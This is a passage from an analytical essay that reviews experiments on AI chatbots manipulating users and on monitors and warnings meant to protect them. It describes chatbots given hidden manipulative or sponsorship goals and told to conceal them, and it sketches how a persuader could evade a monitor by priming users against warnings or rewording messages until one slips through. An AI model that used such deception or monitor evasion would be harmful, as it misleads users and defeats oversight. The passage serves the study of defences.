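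A better explanation is that a warning can improve a decision just by interrupting it. Someone who was about to accept the first hotel stops, looks at the links and sees that the other hotel is cheaper and better rated. They avoid the trap without forming any opinion about the chatbot's motives. Poonsiriwong and colleagues similarly suggest that a brief warning works through quick, automatic thinking, while a written reply uses up attention the person needs for the decision. They did not measure attention, so this is still a guess.

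### Noticing without resisting

People can also recognize manipulation and still go along with it. In the dog trial, they flagged the chatbot's claims to human feelings and memories more often than anything else, at 14 percent, but still followed 73 percent of the recommendations that came with such claims. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a stronger case from an experiment in which a chatbot promoted certain books. Even after the researchers fully explained the manipulation, the share of people who kept the book they chose fell by only about 5 percentage points.

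Following a recommendation despite a warning isn't necessarily irrational. A person who learns that an adviser is biased has reason to discount the advice, but may still not know which choice is right. A chatbot that claims to remember the smell of a Paris bakery is misleading its user, but the bakery may be excellent. Most of the choices in the dog trial were of this kind, so following the recommendation was not always a mistake. People resisted best when the chatbot favored a brand, following only 29 percent of those recommendations. In those cases they had a named alternative to compare, and for the hotels they could also check prices and ratings.

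A political advisor could use this result by linking to the plans when it warns the shopkeeper that a message about the bus lane is one-sided. The link gives the shopkeeper something to check, whereas the warning alone would leave them no better informed about the lane.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) examined how people respond when warned that a chatbot may be manipulating them. In the study, 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked its manipulative replies, and these participants could open a label to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the goal it might serve.

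Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the labels and 3.3 points with them, or 78 percent less. Yet people who saw the labels simply carried on with the conversation in 40 percent of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent, and argued with what it had said about six times as often. People who pushed back on the content tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade from the start. The labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice.

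### Detecting manipulation from the words alone

The 78 percent figure shows what accurate warnings could achieve, but those warnings relied on information that no real monitor would have. Before each reply, the chatbot in that experiment planned its tactic and goal, and the labels came directly from that plan. A manipulative campaign won't share its chatbot's plans with the voter's advisor.

Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect the tactics from the text. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier did barely better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 against their annotations, so the researchers gave up on it.

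By contrast, the two people who checked the conversations in the dog trial scored 0.78 when they judged independently whether a message was manipulative. That chatbot was instructed to be blatant, for example by flattering people openly or inventing memories. Smith and colleagues made their chatbot subtle because participants in an early version spotted the manipulation without help and had little use for the labels. A monitor may be least reliable when people can't see the manipulation themselves, which is when it is most useful.

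The classifier's failure is consistent with the success of the monitor built by Wachowiak and colleagues. A monitor can give useful advice without naming the tactic correctly, and identifying which of 17 tactics is being used is harder than noticing that a broker keeps pushing the same fund.

Some tactics are also harder to detect than others. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on artificial examples of 23 propaganda techniques. The models easily recognized appeals to authority, fear and patriotism, but often missed attacks on someone's reputation and red herrings, which divert attention to an irrelevant point. These models are now old, and newer ones presumably do better, but they may not overcome a problem that the difficult techniques share. Recognizing a red herring, for example, requires knowing what is relevant to the question,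 and political opponents often disagree about that.

Accuracy can also fall between testing and actual use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose their classifier from nine candidates because it agreed with the script on 92 percent of test messages. During the trial, agreement fell to about 80 percent. In the group where the warnings worked best, the classifier averaged about 13 alerts in 28 messages, and roughly a third of these were for messages the script did not mark as manipulative. People will tolerate alerts on nearly half of messages during a 40-minute experiment, but many would probably mute them within a week.

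### Comparison with a simple warning

Like the paragraph that Orchinik and Rand tested, a second warning works without an AI reading the conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Some saw only an "AI-generated" label, which made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue for and the order to conceal its goal. This disclosure halved the chatbot's effect.

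| Experiment | Protection | Outcome | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Labels taken from the chatbot's own plan | Change in belief: 15.3 to 3.3 points | 78% |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Explanatory notes from a monitor | Hidden goals achieved: 65.4% to 30.4% | 54% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Disclosure of the chatbot's instructions | Change in attitude: 12.6 to 6.3 points | 50% |
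| Orchinik and Rand | One general paragraph | Change in attitude, pooled from two experiments | 48% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Immediate warnings from a monitor | Recommendations followed: 71.7% to 53.7% | 25% |

The experiments in the table measured different outcomes, so the table is not a ranking. Three measured how far an opinion moved from where it started. The two with real monitors counted decisions, and some people would have made the "manipulated" decision without any manipulation. If a fifth of participants would have done so in both cases, the monitor of Wachowiak and colleagues reduced the persuader's true effect from 45.4 points to 10.4 (77 percent), and the barking dog reduced it from 51.7 to 33.7 (35 percent). The true share is unknown and surely differed between tasks.

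The persuaders also differed. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued about contested political issues, while the broker was selling a fund that was worse on paper. It should be easier to protect someone from a bad investment than from a reasonable argument about zoning.

The dog trial comes closest to a direct comparison with people. Its briefings, which told people beforehand what to look out for and required no monitor, lowered compliance by about 12 points, compared with 18 for the immediate warnings. Neither briefing was clearly better than nothing or clearly worse than the immediate warnings. So there is good evidence that monitors help, but almost none that they help more than briefings.

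A monitor's main advantage should be that it can stay silent when an assistant is honest. Only Wachowiak and colleagues tested people with both honest and manipulative assistants, and their monitor reduced the manipulative assistants' success by four times as many points as the honest ones'. The general warning paragraph has not been tested this way, so a monitor could turn out to be far better even if both reduce manipulation equally.

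### A second layer of persuasion

Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a monitor is "a second layer of persuasion". It comments on a chatbot's words while the person is reading them, and in their trial it changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. Whoever runs a monitor could use the same method to steer people for their own benefit. The researchers therefore want independent audits of both monitors and the chatbots they watch.

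The monitor in the investment task shows how this can happen without bad intentions. An honest assistant recommended the fund with the best expected return, and the monitor's warnings moved some people toward the fund with the mildest worst case. Both goals are reasonable, but the monitor in effect favored one over the other, and participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 after a single session. If a monitor's warnings were similarly slanted on taxes or policing, they could favor one party for years while each one seemed sensible.

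A monitor also has to read everything people write to their chatbots, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of people rated these conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations and reported less awareness of manipulation. A company that monitored millions of conversations could work out which users were easiest to steer, and a list of those users would be valuable to a political campaign.

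For this reason they argue that monitors should run on the user's own device. Their classifier is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, although in the trial it ran on the researchers' server. Simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that local monitors could be good enough. One of the two models that best balanced stopping manipulators with sparing honest assistants was Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. A local monitor keeps conversations private, but running it locally doesn't remove any bias the model learned in training.

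### Persuaders that adapt and try again

None of these experiments tested a persuader that was trying to defeat the monitor. Wachowiak and colleagues didn't mention a monitor in their persuader's general instructions. The chatbot in the dog trial followed a fixed schedule, and Smith and colleagues' chatbot reported its own tactics.

A real campaign would know that many voters had monitors. Its chatbot could avoid appeals to guilt and urgency and instead present selected facts, a tactic that none of the monitor's instructions cover well. It could also tell people early on that security tools tend to flag any frank discussion of politics, so that a later warning would seem to confirm what the chatbot had said. The reported reductions are therefore best read as protection against persuaders that don't adapt to the monitor.

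The experiments were also short, with at most 15 rounds per conversation, whereas a citizen may face attempts at manipulation for months. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of attempts and its mistakes are independent of one another. It would catch all of 20 attempts about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), so at least one would get through 64 percent of the time. A monitor that catches 99 percent would still miss at least one 18 percent of the time. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, a monitor would have to catch about 99.7 percent of attempts.

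Independence is a strong assumption, and a recent test of AI reliability suggests how wrong it might be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, those five succeeded on an average of 86 percent of the groups. If errors had been independent and equally frequent, that average would have been about 60 percent, so errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

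If a monitor's errors are similarly concentrated, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is lower than 64 percent. In the extreme case, where the monitor always reacts to the same message in the same way and the attacker sends one message 20 times, the chance is 5 percent, but if one gets through, all 20 do. An attacker who finds a message that the monitor misses can use it again on everyone who has the same monitor.

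A campaign may not have to search long for a wording that the monitor misses. In most of the groups where one of the better models made any mistake, it failed on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. A campaign whose message is caught could therefore benefit from rewording it and trying again. Adding a second monitor from another company might help less than expected, because different models tended to fail on the same variant, as 15 of the 18 models did in one group.

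These results show that a model can score high on single attempts and still fail regularly over many attempts, even on easy tasks. They can't show how often a monitor would miss manipulation, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

How much one missed attempt matters depends on what the attacker wants. A monitor that stops 19 of 20 attempts to change someone's view of the minimum wage has prevented most of the harm, since one conversation has a limited effect that mostly fades within months. But a coding assistant trying to get access to someone's files succeeds if the person agrees once, and a voter who believes one false text about their polling station may lose their vote.

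## The cost of filtering too much

The more strictly an advisor screens messages, the more false alarms it raises. A single false alarm may keep one piece of good advice from a person. Repeated false alarms about the same kinds of source can lead to epistemic closure, in which a person's sources only confirm one another. Someone in that state is safe from most propaganda, but nothing from outside can correct their errors.

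### How common manipulation has to be

The monitor tested by Wachowiak and colleagues cut the success of manipulative AIs by 35.0 percentage points, but people with an honest AI made the right decision 8.6 points less often. Suppose a spoiled good decision is exactly as bad as a manipulated one, and let h be the share of a person's conversations in which the other AI is manipulative. The monitor does more good than harm if:

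35.0 × h > 8.6 × (1 − h)

This holds when h is above 8.6/43.6, or about 20 percent. The table applies the same figures to 1,000 conversations.

| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 175 | 43 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 82 |
| 1% | 3.5 | 85 |

At 1 percent, the monitor spoils about 24 good decisions for each bad one it prevents. The true share for ordinary users is unknown and surely depends on the channel. It is probably far below 20 percent for someone who asks a well-known assistant about recipes and tax forms, but could be well above 20 percent for texts from unknown numbers in the last week of a campaign. An advisor that monitored those texts closely and ignored the recipe conversations would do better than one that treated both alike.

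The two kinds of error also often do unequal harm. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as a spoiled one, the monitor does more good than harm once 2.4 percent of conversations are manipulative. A voter who believes the false text about the polling station may lose their vote, while a voter who gets a needless warning about a genuine notice can check it in a minute, so frequent false alarms are acceptable for messages like these.

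The 20 percent figure is uncertain. The trial was too small to rule out a true loss in honest conversations twice as large, which would raise the threshold to about 33 percent. In the researchers' simulations, the monitor prevented 22.3 points of manipulation but made honest assistants lose 14.8, which puts the threshold near 40 percent.

On the other hand, some of the "spoiled" decisions were sensible, such as giving an honest coding assistant a few files instead of a whole folder. A false alarm from the hiring task is harder to excuse. The monitor warned one person that an honest consultant was "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate" just after the person had stated a preference. An honest adviser who knows of a weakness in that candidate should mention it then. Similarly, a friend who hears how someone plans to vote should share anything they know about the candidate that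 the voter doesn't.

In the simulations, the monitor sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings when the other AI was manipulative as when it was honest, but medium-risk warnings were more common when the other AI was honest. A medium-risk warning was therefore, if anything, evidence that the other AI was honest. Hiding these warnings might be a simple way to remove much of the harm with little loss of protection, but this needs to be tested with real people.

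### Honest persuasion that looks like an attack

A strict filter could flag some of the most useful persuasion researchers have studied. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, with evidence chosen to address those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

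In June 2026, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper behind this result. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

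*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed possible causes one at a time to find out why the dialogues work. In the first experiment, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Halving the length of the AI's replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, or telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full dialogue.

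A filter can't distinguish these dialogues from a hostile campaign by their form. In the standard dialogue, an AI instructed to change one person's mind used about 1,200 words and 26 factual claims, all aimed at that person's stated reasons. The AI that beat champion debaters worked in much the same way.

The same method has worked on political beliefs. Before the 2024 US election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (*Dialogues on Democracy*, 2026) tried it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The dialogues reduced their confidence in those claims, most among those who had been most certain. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to another set of harmful beliefs. If a Republican voter had set an advisor to screen out partisan persuasion, it might well have blocked the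 dialogue about the election.

Conversations with an AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and rated the two as about equally unbiased. An advisor that learned what to block from its user's complaints might therefore have blocked the honest AI before the one promoting the conspiracy theory.

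Accuracy separates misleading conversations from honest ones better than style does. When standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, 22.8 percent of its claims were clearly false, compared with 4.5 percent when it argued against them. Each conversation contained about 13 checkable claims that bore directly on the theory. If false claims occur independently, a filter that blocks a conversation at the first false claim would stop about 97 percent of the misleading conversations, but also 45 percent of the honest ones. A filter that waits for a second false claim would stop about 83 percent of the misleading conversations and 11 percent of the honest ones.

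Such a filter would also push persuaders toward the truth, which weakens the harmful ones most. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while its power to debunk them stayed at about 11. False claims then made up 5.9 percent of its claims when promoting and 4.0 percent when debunking. Those shares are too close for the filter to distinguish the two, but the harmful persuasion it would miss was also much weaker.

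### Wrong verdicts on true news

An accuracy filter is only as good as its fact-checks. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw verdicts from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three as true, four as false and the other 13 as unsure.

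When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because people took its uncertainty as mild support. Overall, the verdicts did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

These error rates are out of date, since current models can look up recent news, but people may still react to errors in the same way. A more accurate advisor earns more trust, so each of its remaining mistakes could do more damage. Explanations might make this worse. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that people judged headlines 14 percentage points less accurately after reading deceptive AI explanations than with no feedback. Those explanations were deliberately false, but an advisor could write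 similar ones by mistake.

The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues also suggests that confirming true claims is a better use of fact-checks. Verdicts from human fact-checkers improved discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because they raised belief in true headlines. Yet *Fact-check?* (2026) finds that correction systems rarely tell people that something is true. On X, for example, contributors to Community Notes can write that a post is not misleading, but the system cannot show users such a note. An advisor designed only to warn would also leave this out. Confirming that a surprising notice from the election office is genuine could do as much good as a warning.

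### A bubble or an echo chamber

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other voices, often because their friends and feeds happen to leave them out. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust outsiders, so they can hear an opposing argument and still dismiss it. A bubble may burst as soon as the missing information arrives, but contact with critics can strengthen an echo chamber, because its members expected an attack and take the criticism as confirmation.

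An advisor that silently blocks messages creates a bubble, which is bad but easy to break. If the advisor hides from a shopkeeper every letter that supports a bus lane, a single conversation with a customer can undo the effect.

An advisor that warns people about messages is more likely to create an echo chamber than one that blocks them. After 200 warnings that the bus lane campaign is manipulative, the shopkeeper may dismiss its next letter as another trick, even if the letter is entirely accurate. An advisor that summarizes each opposing argument and then refutes it comes close to McGuire's inoculation procedure, which can protect a false belief as well as a true one. Replacing blocks with warnings to remedy a bubble could therefore leave people in an echo chamber, which is harder to escape.

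The effect of a warning depends on whether it is about a claim or its source. If the advisor points out that a letter gives the wrong width for the road, the shopkeeper can check the plans and still read the next letter fairly. But calling the campaign itself dishonest lowers the shopkeeper's trust in everything it sends later. A source that lies repeatedly does deserve less trust, but the advisor should be able to show its record of false claims, and the source should be able to regain trust.

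Nguyen argues that people usually leave echo chambers by coming to trust someone outside. Nguyen's examples include Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and abandoned the movement after a Jewish fellow student began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. From the outside, a patient friendship between people who disagree deeply looks a lot like the attack Wei Dai described, in which an AI uses a long, friendly conversation to move someone toward a chosen belief. A filter strict enough to stop that attack could also block friendships like Black's.

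### Writing for other people's filters

Filters also affect what people are willing to say. If they flag whatever is unusual for a sender, as Dai feared, they will also flag people who sincerely change their minds. Dai imagined the sender's own AI warning that the message would make the recipient's AI more suspicious and might get the sender blocked, then asking whether to send it anyway. Moral and philosophical progress would then depend more on what the filters let through than on what people thought.

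Even mild pressure of this kind could add up. Suppose the prompt deters one in five people from sending an unfamiliar argument, but no one from sending a familiar one. An unfamiliar argument that ten people must pass on in turn would get through only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The arguments lost this way could include good ones, such as the case for giving women the vote, which was once unfamiliar.

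Dai also feared that a bad filter could become impossible to fix. People would have to work together to improve it, but the filter would treat any proposed change as a possible attempt to weaken its defenses. Christiano's alternative, judging messages by their effects, would at least not penalize a message for being unusual.

### Comfortable private worlds

If each citizen's advisor screens messages differently, the public could split into groups that no longer share an understanding of events. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this worry about personalized news. He argued that democracy needs people to come across material they did not choose and to have some experiences in common, and that perfectly personalized news would deprive them of both.

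"Hall of Mirrors", the contest entry about separate media bubbles, imagines an extreme version of this. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about it, Michael Vassar, one of its three creators, describes a world where the course of people's lives depends almost entirely on which commercial or open-source products reach them first and draw them into one bubble or another. The largest bubble is Chinese and broadly neo-Confucian, and its machines help people express gratitude to their parents in the prescribed way. In America, elected officials no longer pursue legislation and mainly influence their supporters instead.

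Yet most people in this world live calmly. AI has improved medicine and therapy, and the bubbles help sustain the people inside them. The story is fiction, and its bubbles did not begin as protection from propaganda, so it can't show that advisors would have this effect. But it makes it easier to imagine people being closed off without being unhappy. People who are comfortable and well cared for have little reason to look for what their systems leave out.

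Early evidence suggests that people choose AI fact-checkers along party lines. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary research in which Republicans on X tended to ask Grok for fact-checks instead of the more neutral Perplexity. These checks at least appear as public replies, so people who disagree can see them and object, which they can't do when an advisor gives its verdict to one person in private.

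The evidence on feeds is less alarming. Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). The change had no measurable effect on polarization, views of the candidates or belief in false claims. If less like-minded material made so little difference, somewhat more of it might not do much harm either. But these users could still encounter other views elsewhere, which would be harder for someone whose personal advisor screened all their channels.

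### Choosing to be shielded

Epistemic paternalism means controlling what information people receive, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the term in 1991, gave the example of courts that withhold some evidence from jurors because it might mislead them. A personal advisor seems to avoid this problem because its user has chosen it and can switch it off. A user might ask it to hide material designed to enrage them, as a smoker might ask a friend to hide their cigarettes.

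It is harder to make an informed choice about a filter than about cigarettes. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI systems usually give no sign of when they are failing, so people can't tell when to rely on them and when to question them. A filter that blocks messages is an extreme case, because the user never sees the messages it wrongly blocks. The user may be satisfied with it for years without knowing how often it is wrong.

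People may also lose the ability to manage without an advisor. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students gave better comments on one another's work when an AI prompted them. After the prompts stopped, their comments became shorter and more generic. The study wasn't long-term, but it suggests that help with judging may not teach people to judge. A citizen who switches off an advisor after ten years might be less able to spot manipulation than one who never had an advisor.

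In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues more broadly against AI that guides people toward what is supposedly good for them. Nudges change what people choose by changing how their options appear, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus worries that AI could nudge people in so much of life that "soft paternalism" would become a kind of soft totalitarianism, and that people would stop learning from their own separate attempts to find the truth.

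Sunstein has defended nudges by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some form. A defender of AI filters could add that some message has to be at the top of the screen. Koralus replies that many old cities have layouts that nobody planned, so a layout doesn't have to be planned. An advisor could sort messages by date, or by a rule its user wrote, and neither would require a judgment about what the user should believe.

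This reply is persuasive about messages in general but less so about manipulation, because people want a shield to protect them from messages they would misjudge. The strength of a user's consent depends on what they are consenting to. Someone who blocks threats, or fundraising appeals after ten at night, knows fairly well what they will miss, but someone who blocks "manipulative arguments" lets the advisor decide which arguments are manipulative and can't know which ones it will choose.

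Other people also have an interest in what a user's advisor filters out. If a voter's advisor screens out distressing accounts of police misconduct, the voter may be content, but the people who suffered it lose a chance to be heard by someone whose vote affects them. Filtering advertisements raises no comparable problem, so a user's wish to be shielded should count for more there than in politics.

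### Leaving a way in for corrections

An advisor that labels a suspicious message, or puts it in a folder the user can open, lets the user discover its mistakes. False alarms still have drawbacks, as they did with the monitor tested by Wachowiak and colleagues, which could only advise. But some kinds of notice may leave honest persuasion largely intact. In one version of the dialogues in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the notice. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so the notice may still have made the dialogues moderately less persuasive.

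That contrasts encouragingly with the warning tested by Orchinik and Rand, which roughly halved chatbots' influence on contested political issues. Perhaps people who know they are facing a persuader discount weak or one-sided arguments but still respond to strong evidence. This explanation needs a direct test, though, because the wording of the notices and the topics both differed.

Corrections can also undo manipulation that gets through. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an AI talked people into a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told them that the AI had misled them, and another conversation with an AI rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction came at once and targeted the exact claims people had just read, which real corrections seldom do. Still, it worked, and a filter that blocked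 every AI with a persuasive aim would have blocked it. That is a reason to consider whether an advisor lets corrections through as well as how many attacks it stops.

Some designs would go further and invite disagreement. Koralus proposes AI that asks Socratic questions instead of steering people to an answer. Buijsman and colleagues recommend adding friction when people make choices, so that they stop and consider whether a decision reflects their own values. Both proposals rest on argument, and neither paper tests its design on voters.

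Simply showing people the other side can backfire. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following a Twitter bot that shared messages from the opposing side. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats showed no significant change. The conspiracy dialogues did better, probably because they addressed the reasons each person gave. An advisor with a setting for challenges could therefore ask its user to explain a belief, then find the best evidence against that explanation. Since one tailored message had most of the effect of a full dialogue, this might take only a few minutes a week.

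Many people might never use such a setting. When DeVerna and colleagues made their fact-checks optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them and the other half opened only a few.

Re-ranking a feed changes the order of posts without deleting any. Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) that used a language model to find posts on X expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign, moving these posts down the feed made people feel about 2 points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale. The extension worked without the platform's cooperation, as a personal advisor would have to.

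This is some of the best evidence that a gentle filter can help in ordinary use, though it concerns hostility and does not show that people became better informed. A post moved far down a feed may also go unread, so re-ranking can come close to blocking. When the researchers moved the hostile posts up instead, people's feelings toward the other party cooled by about as much as moving the posts down had warmed them.

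## Advisors that are instructed to steer their users

An advisor can screen other people's messages for manipulation, but its own messages reach the user unchecked unless a separate monitor reads them. Anyone who can instruct the advisor can therefore bypass its protection, however good it is at catching manipulation by others.

### An advisor's advantages as a persuader

The companies that texted voters in 2026 struggled to get replies. An advisor doesn't have this problem, because its user comes to it with questions, perhaps every day, and usually assumes it is neutral. Those questions also reveal what the user worries about. The user can't easily discover what the advisor leaves out, and nobody else sees what it writes, so a candidate it misrepresents can't reply.

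Of these advantages, personal details and regular access may add little by themselves. The hidden persuader that Velez and colleagues tested barely moved opinions, but it had to slip its remarks into conversations about other things. When a voter asks an advisor which of six school board candidates to support, the election is the topic of the conversation, and the advisor decides how to cover it, including which candidates get more than a sentence.

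An AI built to protect people has the same weakness. In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an AI that would respond for users when websites ask to collect their personal data, and warns that vendors' incentives could lead it to serve vendors instead.

### An experiment with sponsored books

The best measurement of how control over the options affects people's choices comes from the shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In these experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks each chose one to receive from a catalog of 5,495 titles. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

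| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

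The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Random choices would have produced about 20 percent in the middle column. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that described every book neutrally made no clear difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the rate, and the researchers found no significant differences between the five models. Concealing the persuasion lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points, because the chatbot tailored its praise less and described the other books more fully. Even so, people chose sponsored books almost twice as often as they did on the search page, and only 14.6 percent reported any bias.

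The chatbots mostly steered people without lying. They fabricated details in descriptions of sponsored books only 3 percentage points more often than in descriptions of other books. When they weren't told to hide their intent, the chatbots wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book and attached caveats to its rivals. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. This is a correlation, since the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each person. But it suggests that a fact-checker would have found little to flag, because a dull description can be accurate.

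After choosing, people could trade their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups, so the steered readers valued their choices about as much as anyone else. The steering may look fairly harmless here because the sponsored books were selected at random and were presumably as good as the rest, whereas real sponsors may pay most to promote what people wouldn't choose unaided.

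### Why a warning did less here than in politics

The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, but the drop could have been due to chance. They removed about 15 percent of the persuasive chatbot's effect, measured against the search page, and at most about a third, given the margin of error. The paragraph that Orchinik and Rand tested cut political persuasion by 48 percent. The comparison within the book experiments is imperfect because the group with labels took part a few weeks after the group without them.

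The researchers suggest that people saw the labels but did not apply them to what the chatbot said. A label marks one book as sponsored but does not show that the chatbot has just disparaged the other four. The wording may also have mattered, since Orchinik and Rand's paragraph explained how an AI can mislead, whereas these readers learned mainly that the chatbot would promote some products.

Another possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that people resist best when they have an alternative to fall back on, as in the trial with the barking dog. Someone with a view on the minimum wage can discount a chatbot's arguments and keep that view, but someone looking for a novel has no earlier choice to keep. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so those who distrusted the chatbot still had only the same few books and descriptions to choose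 from.

In many votes, as in choosing a book, people start without a settled opinion. Most people know what they think of the presidential candidates, but they may never have heard of anyone running for county judge. If the explanation is right, warnings protect people less when they are undecided, which is also when they are more likely to ask an advisor.

### Sponsored flights and payday loans

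Asking for a comparison can work much better than a warning. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test by Wu and colleagues in which the instructions for a travel site's chatbot mention the site's sponsorship deals with three airlines. A simulated customer wants to fly to Mumbai. The chatbot can recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700.

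Ten open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53 percent of the time. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0 percent and zero. The table puts the two prices side by side, which makes the better deal obvious. A table would help less with candidates for office, because somebody has to choose which issues to include, and one that covers tax plans but omits policing may favor one side. An operator could also instruct the chatbot to slant any table a user requests.

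In another test, the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote payday lenders, and the customer described serious money trouble. The open-weight models mentioned these lenders or their loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted keywords, so the totals may include replies that advised against the loans. They checked 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2 percent, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate several times higher. Most of the models are small or old, and today's leading assistants may refuse such instructions more often.

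GPT-4o, one of the older models, recommended the sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, down from about 71 percent in the original test. Maier and colleagues think later safety training is the simplest explanation. The change was an improvement, but it also means that an advisor can become much more or less loyal to its users while keeping the same name.

### Advertising in assistants at the end of 2026

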